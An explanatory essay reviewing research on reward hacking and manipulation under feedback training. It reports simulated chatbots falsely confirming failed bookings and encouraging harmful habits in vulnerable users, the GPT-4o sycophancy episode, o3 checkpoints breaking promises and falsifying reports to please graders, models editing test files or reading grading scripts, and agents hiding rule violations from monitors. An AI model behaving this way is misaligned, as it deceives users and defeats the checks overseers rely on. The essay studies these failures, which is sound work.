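Users who click thumbs-up are rating their own conversation with a chatbot, whereas paid raters usually judge someone else's. By the time users give a rating, they may have told the chatbot about their job, health or marriage. The chatbot can then influence the person who supplies the reward by whichever route works best on them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated training on such ratings to find out what a language model would learn.

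### The training loop

The learner was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The learner talks to simulated users. Another model has written their situations and opening messages.
2. A model that takes the user's perspective rates each of the learner's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
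4. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method that works from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, makes replies from the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies from the thumbs-down conversations less likely.

The updated learner then starts the next round, and training continues until ratings stop rising.

Training only on the conversations with the most extreme ratings can spread a rare behaviour quickly. If eight of 160 conversations (5%) contain a lie, and those eight earn the highest ratings, they make up eight of the ten thumbs-up examples. This may help explain why harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the original model had almost always behaved well.

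The learner received fresh ratings of its latest behaviour in every round, so it did not train against a frozen reward model. But the simulated users had no memory of earlier rounds, whereas real customers who had arrived at an airport without a ticket would trust the next confirmation less.

### What the learner did in four settings

Williams and colleagues built four settings with 28 sub-settings and about 128,000 opening situations. The therapy setting, for example, has sub-settings for gambling, smoking and theft, and the booking setting has one each for flights, hotels, restaurants and events.

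| Setting | Sub-settings | What the learner came to do | What raised the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 4 | Said that a failed booking had worked | Belief route |
| Booking | same 4 | Talked the user out of the booking | Preference or belief route |
| Booking | same 4 | Carried on as if nothing had failed | Belief route |
| Advice on a risky act | 8 | Left out the risks, so that more users tried it | State route, with help from the belief route |
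| Therapy | 12 | Encouraged harmful habits | A wish for approval that the user already had |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreed strongly, however extreme the view | A wish for agreement that the user already had |

In the booking setting, the assistant calls a booking tool and the tool returns an error, but the user sees neither the call nor the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the problem. Like hiding the CUDA error, falsely confirming the booking exploits what the evaluator can't see, but here the learner can state the falsehood outright.

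Sometimes the learner instead asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoids the bad rating that admitting the error would bring, but which route it takes depends on the user. If they learn about the error and are still glad to stay at home, the learner has changed what they want. If they feel tricked, the high rating depended on a false belief. Researchers could easily test this on simulated users by showing them the error message and asking for a second rating.

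The learner also sometimes ignored the error and asked the user for more details, which left the user believing that the booking was still under way. This delayed the point at which the user had a failure to rate, much as Cursor's coding agent put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

In the advice setting, a user is unsure about trying something such as online bingo. A model estimates from the conversation how likely they are to do it, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Those who go ahead have a good time and give higher ratings afterwards, so the learner gains by playing down the risks. We can call this the state route if the ratings would fall once the good mood had passed. Leaving out the risks also uses the belief route, because the user chooses without knowing them.

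The political and therapy settings are different because the users wanted agreement from the start. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medication from work and replacing it after a win. The trained model's reply described this as a "temporary loan". The tests for the four routes may not flag this case, since a user with the same wants, fully informed and well rested, might still reward the reply. That classification would change if the pharmacist took the reply as evidence that the plan was safe, because the rating would then rest partly on a false belief. Williams and colleagues call all the behaviours they studied *feedback gaming*, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values.

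The behaviour also spread between settings. A model trained only to give advice on risky acts lied consistently about bookings. The same training also made three models from Google's Gemma-2 family more harmful, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

In the therapy setting, many real users would prefer difficult but useful advice to encouragement of a habit they regret. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful influence could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the learner came to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately.

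To gain from harmful encouragement, the learner has to target it at gameable users. Suppose that it raises ratings by 2 points among the 2% of users who are gameable and lowers them by 2 points among everyone else. Giving it to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 2 − 0.98 × 2 = −1.92 points. If the learner can recognize the gameable users and gives it only to them, the average rises by 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 points, a tiny gain with no offsetting loss.

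In the main experiment, the learner could easily tell which users were gameable, because their profiles suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Follow-up experiments used equal numbers of both kinds of user and removed that hint. The learner picked up the harmful behaviour faster when the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour than when they mentioned gullibility, possibly because a safety-trained model is especially careful with someone described as gullible.

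In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the learner could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so about 79% of its harmful conversations were with gameable users. If these rates stayed the same when gameable users were 2% of the population, only 7% of its harmful conversations would be with them, and most of its harmful replies would get bad ratings. Williams and colleagues therefore expect the rates to depend on how common gameable users are.

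Targeted harm is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. Standard tests can also miss it, because their prompts may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people. The written reasoning is weak evidence of intent, because it may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

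### Safety data and a model judge

Williams and colleagues tried continuing the safety training by mixing in examples from two public collections of safety comparisons at every round. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those scores could have concluded that the problem was smaller than it was.

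They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a longer list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every case, and combining them did not reliably help.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the learner from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then more often talked users out of booking. The judge let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions explicitly classed hiding an error from the user as deception. Talking users out of booking may be worse than a false confirmation in one respect, since a traveller will eventually discover a false confirmation but may never learn that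 the booking failed if they give up the trip.

In the therapy and political settings, by contrast, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the learner still became harmful by training on what remained. The judge's veto limits how harmful a single example can be, but user ratings still determine which of the remaining examples count as good. If the judge discards everything above 2 on a five-point scale of harm, and users prefer a 1.9 to a 1, training moves the model toward 1.9. The model can then generalize beyond the examples it saw.

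### How far simulated feedback limits the conclusions

Simulated users, not real people, rated all of these conversations. In most settings, the simulated user was the same Llama model that the learner started from, so the learner may have exploited that model's quirks rather than traits that people share. Every simulated user also rated every reply, whereas real ratings come only from users who choose to click.

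The learner also had little chance to get a better rating honestly. The booking tool failed in every conversation, and the error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, so the learner could not improve its rating by booking the trip. Similarly, in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, shortened passages kept the learner from finding the right answer. The booking experiment shows what a learner does when deception is nearly the only way to gain reward, but not how often it would deceive if the tool usually worked. In the advice setting, trying the risky act always led to a good experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

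They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it is, and that the result with 2% gameable users means the average simulated user need not be realistic. The second point is fair, but a profile in the simulation predicted exactly how a user would rate harmful advice, while real people give weaker clues and rate less consistently. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. But these platforms are companion apps, which also attract unusually personal conversations, so the overlap is weak evidence that training on feedback caused the harm.

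The simulations therefore show that a simple training method can lead a model to exploit these incentives, and that filtering out the worst examples may not prevent this. They are not a basis for estimating how often it would happen in a real product.

### The GPT-4o update

A real product had trouble with the same signal about six months later. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o between Thursday, April 24, 2025, and the following day. GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

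OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

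An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on signals that reflect users' approval. If the approval signals have a weight of w and the primary signal the rest, flattery leads by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

At a weight of 20%, flattery trails by 0.4. A single change that raises the weight to 30% leaves flattery trailing by 0.1. Two changes of that size raise the weight to 40%, and flattery leads by 0.2. In the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 7.4 if both changes are made and reduces them by nearly two thirds if only one is made. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or said what the primary signal measures.

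Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the simulations, a profile let the learner tailor its replies to each user. Memory could have a similar effect, since a record of what a user thinks makes it easier for a model to agree with them.

It is also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, while the later post describes an additional reward signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way. Neither post reports a version trained without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy it caused.

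### Choosing by approval twice

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage with those for the existing model. These users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

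User approval could thus favour flattery both in training, where it influenced which replies became more likely, and at launch, where it influenced which model was released to everyone. If test users rate flattery highly, their ratings cannot reveal that training has exploited that tendency. If candidate models vary as much in flattery as in quality, and both raise approval by the same amount, picking the candidate with the highest approval increases flattery, on average, as much as quality.

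Usage figures cover later visits, so the launch decision could also favour a model that makes people want to come back. In the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, selection among whole learners similarly revealed longer-term incentives. There is no evidence that OpenAI's model had learned a strategy for bringing people back.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, and it promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good. It did not say it would stop training on user feedback. In its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Other companies also find such data useful. Meta has trained on heart reactions, and Cursor has trained on programmers' responses.

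### Do people rate agreeable answers higher?

OpenAI said only that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Experiments published since support this, although the size of the effect depends on which answers the agreeable one is compared with.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined having done something that users of an online forum had judged wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the supportive replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale, or about 9–15%. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to use the supportive chatbot again.

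Support also changed what people believed. Participants who received it rated themselves 1.0 to 2.1 points more in the right and were less willing to apologize or make amends. Some of the higher ratings may therefore have come through the belief route, because people who are convinced they are right will think a supportive reply is accurate. Telling participants about the forum's verdict and asking them to rate the reply again would have tested this.

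The other chatbot in the live study, however, had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The 9–15% difference may therefore be partly a penalty for condemning people. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as support.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three versions had instructions to put accuracy first, to agree gently, or to agree strongly, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, participants were 0.64 points less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one, and they found it less respectful and less trustworthy. In a separate test where simulated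 users kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly agreeable one.

Yet the two agreeable versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time, whereas an even-handed model would average 50%. A blunt chatbot may raise its ratings a lot by becoming as agreeable as a typical one, but only a little by flattering users more than that. However, with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small advantage that training on millions of clicks would pick up. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the way the chatbot did it.

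Too much agreement can reduce trust. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that a complimentary manner raised trust by making the model seem more present. But when a complimentary model also adopted users' opinions, it seemed less authentic and people trusted it less. People can recognize strong sycophancy when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the average rating of highly sycophantic chatbots was 2.32 standard deviations above that of less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that average would exceed about 99% of the ratings of the less sycophantic chatbots.

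People can recognize flattery and still like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, found some users who no longer trusted its judgments and others who valued its support, which they compared to established psychotherapy techniques. The latter may rate the chatbot highly even though they know it would praise almost anyone, in which case correcting their beliefs would not lower the rating.

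An AI can also influence people without changing how they rate it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a participant's background and values, 59% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Participants rated the AI's quality, trustworthiness and likeability about the same in both cases. Training on approval would therefore do little to reinforce this kind of influence, and developers would not be able to detect it from approval scores.

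### From users' ratings to a sycophantic reward

Even when raters like answers that agree with the user, training does not necessarily make such answers more common. Shapira and colleagues, whose general condition for the spread of a trait also applied to alignment tampering, work out which patterns of judgments lead a reward model to favour agreement with a mistaken user. They pair answers that agree with the user with answers that correct the user, and take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judgments, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when these log-odds average above zero.

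This differs from asking which kind of answer wins more often, because a few mistakes that raters firmly reject can outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but in the tenth it makes such a glaring error that it wins only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer still wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

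Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When a reward model picked the best of several answers, choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

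Thumbs-up data may be worse in this respect. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will not penalize agreement with it. With thumbs-up data, the rater is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt. In the example above, if the user who made the glaring error does not notice it and prefers agreement 60% of the time in that case too, the average log-odds rise from −0.09 to 0.41. Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture yet. Researchers could do so by having both the people who asked the questions and strangers rate the same answers, then training a reward model on each set of ratings.

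### Which routes explain the episode

The published facts about GPT-4o fit several routes. Flattery may have cheered users up just before they rated an answer, and validation may have convinced them that their ideas were better than they were. Some users probably simply liked agreement, in which case the model gained approval without changing anything about them. The thumbs signal came only from people who chose to click, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the update changed who clicked. There is also no evidence that the model changed what users wanted. Showing that would require following the same people over time.

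The update did well in a user test and was rolled back within days, but this contrast doesn't settle the matter either. People may have enjoyed the praise until the novelty wore off, which would point to the state route. They may have stopped believing it when they found that the model praised everyone, which would point to the belief route. Or nobody may have changed their mind, and the small test group may have differed from the users who objected after the launch.

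OpenAI could have separated these explanations by asking the test group to rate the same conversations again a week later, after telling a random half of them how often the model gave similar praise to others. Lower ratings in both halves would suggest that a passing mood had helped raise the original ratings, provided that ratings of the older model's answers had not fallen as much. A further drop among those told about the praise would indicate a false belief. If ratings stayed high in both halves, these users probably wanted agreement, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to provide it.

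## Graders that are programs or models: OpenAI's o3 training checkpoints

In much of the training for programming and mathematics, a program supplies the reward, for example by running unit tests on the learner's code. Developers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). For tasks without a simple check, another language model often does the scoring. A chatbot can cheer up, convince or drive away human raters, but it can't do this to unit tests, so the routes that work on people may fail or take a different form. Training with automated graders may also teach a learner to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when users or developers want something else.

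Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026. The study measures how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Reward-seeking is not a fifth route, because a reward-seeker whose grader rewards only good work will do good work. But a learner that attends to its grader is probably more likely to find a route that earns reward.

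### Two copies with opposite beliefs

When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that follows the developers' intentions. Researchers can tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the grader. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt works poorly, because models may recognize a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the style users were said to prefer.

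Højmark and colleagues instead used *synthetic document finetuning*. They trained models further on thousands of AI-written memos, articles and transcripts that present an invented claim as fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on that information, so the trained models can't just copy the behaviour.

Suppose that, according to the documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Inferences of this second kind caused trouble in early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply and switched to comprehensions.

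The solution is to train two copies of the model. One learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. If the copies use comprehensions in shares p₁ and p₂ of their programs, the measure is

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over users'. A model that followed users' preferences would produce a negative gap, because each copy also has information about what users prefer. The log-odds help when a model already uses one style 95% of the time, since the percentage can rise by at most five points.

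The team tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. But on three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model already leaning toward the grader. Changes between versions of a model are therefore better evidence than the gap for any single version.

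### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken at different stages of a training run meant only to improve its capabilities. None had undergone safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The team finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, two directions of belief and six pairs of authorities. The pairs were drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. The balance among those three changed comparatively little, which suggests that later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on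 the other two.

The choice between loops and comprehensions has no moral weight, so the team also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

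| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards task completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In one transcript, which the team selected as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure and reasoned that the tests would fail without the tool. It then made the promise and broke it, describing its plan as "explicit deception". The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

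The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents. Believing that the grader rewards task completion therefore didn't make the model break more promises, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep them. The late checkpoint could keep its promises, but its decision to do so depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because both mention honesty so often.

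The model deceives the supervisor here, not the grader. The experiment shows that a model's belief about its evaluator can outweigh its belief about what its developers want, but it does not show a model influencing its evaluator.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where both had learned to pass unit tests by editing the test files. The gpt-oss-120b version shifted toward whichever the grader favored, comprehensions or loops, by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The Kimi K2.5 version shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

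The evidence from a real company's training comes from one run and mostly from short tasks. Later checkpoints might also recall the documents more often because they reason for longer, but the team found that neither this nor the other explanations they examined could account for the increase. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the method may not have worked on that model. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

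### A habit or a goal?

A common objection to calling models reward-seeking is that reward strengthens behaviour without becoming something the learner wants. A model can earn high reward without a concept of reward, a point Højmark and colleagues credit to Alex Turner. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every situation in training.

The o3 results partly answer this objection. Fixed coding habits alone would not explain why a model would change its style to suit a grader described in memos. The checkpoints also reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal such reasoning. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but the data provided indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model chose to satisfy the grader. Bronson Schoen, another co-author of the study, has noted that in many coding environments models reason about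 and search for a literal "grader", not a person who approves or disapproves.

But reward could have strengthened a habit of doing whatever the grader seems to reward, which the objection allows. The study doesn't establish whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification by its developers. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motives plausible. The results also don't imply that a model would pay attention to its grader everywhere, since it might do so in coding tasks but not in casual conversation.

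### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread in training because it correlates with reward, as the word "AI" did in the alignment tampering experiments. Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. If training changes only how common each kind of attempt is, the equation is another form of the rule that Shapira and colleagues derived, weighted by how strongly training multiplies each attempt.

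Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 50% of the rest. If each group is weighted by its success rate, the share of attempts with such reasoning rises to 11.8% after one round and 81% after 20. In a small simulated learner, Soubki and colleagues found that the equation closely tracked the rise of traits positively correlated with reward and the fall of negatively correlated traits, although the reward never depended on the trait.

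The 10-point advantage might not last for 20 rounds, though, because the model can also improve at the task without thinking about the grader. *Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, explores this in a mathematical toy model. For each training environment, it tracks how often a model reasons about reward and how well it performs with and without that reasoning. Both kinds of performance improve with practice and can eventually become perfect. Reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts with an advantage that lasts long enough for it to spread, or if performance with that reasoning improves quickly enough to overtake performance without it.

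Variety can help reward-seeking because practice at predicting graders in one environment partly carries over to others. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, split evenly across its environments, and a tenth of the practice at predicting graders carries over from each environment to every other. A trick that works in only one environment gets practice only there. With 10 environments, the trick gets 100 attempts' worth of practice and predicting graders gets 100 + 0.1 × 900 = 190. With 100 environments, the trick gets 10 and predicting graders gets 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 109. The ratio of practice at predicting graders to practice at the trick rises from about 2 to 11, although the total amount of training is the same.

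In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to dominate. The relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasizes the starting point, describing "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

These results assume that reward-seeking helps performance on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. If the ordinary skill in the example also carried over at 10%, it would get as much practice, and variety would give reward-seeking no advantage. One commenter on the essay noted that arithmetic generalizes widely without being reward-seeking. Another argued that if a reward-seeker still needs the local skill in each environment, training that skill directly may work better.

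Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training set-ups and models. The o3 results are compatible with the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, but they do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run, not runs with different amounts of variety. A direct test would train the same model for the same number of attempts on 10 environments and on 100, then compare the gaps.

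### Text that scores well without being good

Model judges share some human weaknesses. They often score long or flattering answers higher than they deserve, and stock phrases that suggest reasoning or social consensus can also raise an answer's score. Misleading a judge about an answer's quality is much like the belief route, and the same test applies, which is whether the score would change if the judge had the facts.

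This comparison does not hold when the text is meaningless. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find meaningless text that a leading reward model would score highly, using only the scores as feedback.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish found by training, method A | 33.6 | 97.6% |
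| Gibberish found by training, method B | 43.8 | 100% |

The gibberish is better described as exploiting an error in how the reward model computes scores than as deceiving it the way a person is deceived. The text makes no claim that facts could correct, and the reward model already has all of it. The error doesn't extend to all nonsense, since the reward model scored random text very low. A person would immediately recognize the text as gibberish, so this weakness does not carry over from the program to people, whereas the errors in the experiments by Wen and colleagues may have.

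Ordinary RLHF would be less likely to find such text because it penalizes drifting away from normal language, a penalty Zhang and colleagues did not use. Suppose a reference model gives each token of a 2,000-token piece of gibberish a chance of 1 in 1,000. A learner that always wrote that text would incur a penalty of β × 2,000 × ln 1,000, or about 13,800β. With β at 0.1, this is about 1,380 points, far more than the 26 points by which method B beat GPT-5. With β at 0.001, as in the PPO experiments on alignment tampering, it is only about 14 points, so the gibberish would still outscore GPT-5's answers.

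Hiding something from a grader resembles the belief route more closely. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. The model submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes when concealment increases reward. The agent it analyzes earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

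Suppose success is worth 10 points, breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 40% to 90%, and getting caught carries a 20-point penalty. Breaking the rule gains 5 points on average before penalties, so it raises the agent's expected score whenever the monitor catches less than 25% of violations. If the monitor catches 30%, breaking the rule loses 1 point on average. If the agent learns to hide violations better and the rate falls to 15%, breaking the rule gains 2 points. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe. The argument is about incentives and does not show how often real agents learn to evade monitors.

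### Judges whose criteria change

A model judge usually works from instructions that describe what to assess. Text in an answer can interfere with those instructions, which is the nearest counterpart to changing what a person wants. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues review, structured nonsense disrupted the evaluation template, and even trivial models then received high scores. Researchers could distinguish this from persuasion by checking whether the judge would give the same score with its original criteria restored.

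But a frozen judge applies its original criteria to the next answer. The conspiracy recommender could give up reward at first because Bob's new tastes made up for the loss over many later steps. A learner facing a frozen judge gets no later benefit, so changing the judge's criteria has to increase the learner's reward within the same evaluation. The ethical problem of which version of a person has authority also doesn't carry over straightforwardly, since the developers' instructions provide a standard independent of the judge.

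In some setups, training also changes the judge. In a small project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), Qwen3.5-2B rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and was trained on those ratings in 60 runs. The ratings themselves earned reward only for being valid numbers, not for being high. In one run, the model still came to call its answer "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". Such self-praise may have raised the judge's ratings, or the judge's standards may have shifted, since the learner and judge were the same model. Scoring the final answers with the original model would help separate these explanations, because training hasn't changed its standards.

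### Attention without moods

The state route is much less effective against a model judge that scores each answer separately. Such a judge doesn't carry fatigue or amusement from one answer to the next, though a judge that keeps earlier conversations in its input could still be affected by them. The closest counterpart to fatigue would be an answer so long that the judge gives too little weight to an error in it.

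A judge that prefers long answers may have learned to score length highly, so the preference is not evidence that its attention lapses on long texts. Zhang and colleagues found that the score in one of their attacks rose sharply when the reward model received the full text, which shows that length mattered but not that attention lapsed. A better experiment would insert the same error into short and long answers that are otherwise equally good, and measure how much it lowers the score of each.

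The consistency of automated graders also makes their mistakes easier to exploit. Human raters' mistakes partly cancel out when they differ, but a frozen reward model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same text. In the formula for correlated raters, its repeated scores have a correlation of 1, so 1,000 scores of the same text provide as much information as one. A learner that finds a weakness can keep exploiting it for the rest of the training run.

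### Changing which checks run

A learner can't drive away a program as it can a dissatisfied person, but it can get a similar effect if it has permission to change the grading process. A coding agent that marks difficult tests to be skipped changes which checks contribute to the reward, just as the collection route changes which people contribute to it. The agent can also change the criteria by rewriting what a test expects. Redwood Research's models learned to modify test files because training rewarded accepted solutions without examining how the models had obtained them.

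*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports on four games with different loopholes, including one that lets models tamper with the reward and one in which models evaluate themselves. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Because the researchers built the loopholes into the games, the results show that models can learn such behaviour, but not how often ordinary training environments allow it.

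A model can read a grader without changing it. In some of the tests that Højmark and colleagues analyzed, the o3 checkpoints searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by the organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. A model that learns what the tests contain can tailor its answer to them. Rerunning the original tests would expose a model that had edited them, but a tailored answer would pass again, so only new tests could show whether the program works.

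## Which training methods reward which route

Which route training rewards depends on what the learner can influence before it receives its reward and whether training credits it for that influence, whether the grader is a program or a person. The reward formula alone is often not enough to determine either. Carroll and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper on manipulation that finding a system's incentives requires looking at its whole training setup, including the data.

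### Six methods compared

- *One round of labels with a frozen reward model.* Raters finish their work before training starts. The learner can't influence them, and each answer earns the score that the reward model predicts.
- *Repeated rounds of fresh labels.* Raters judge the learner's latest answers, developers update the reward model, and training resumes. The learner can affect what raters see, believe and want by the next round, but each answer usually gets credit only for its own score.
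- *Live user ratings or retention.* Users react to their own conversations and may come back. An answer gets credit for whatever the reaction or the return visit reflects.
- *Multi-turn training.* The score covers a whole conversation, so an early reply gets credit for its effect on later ratings.
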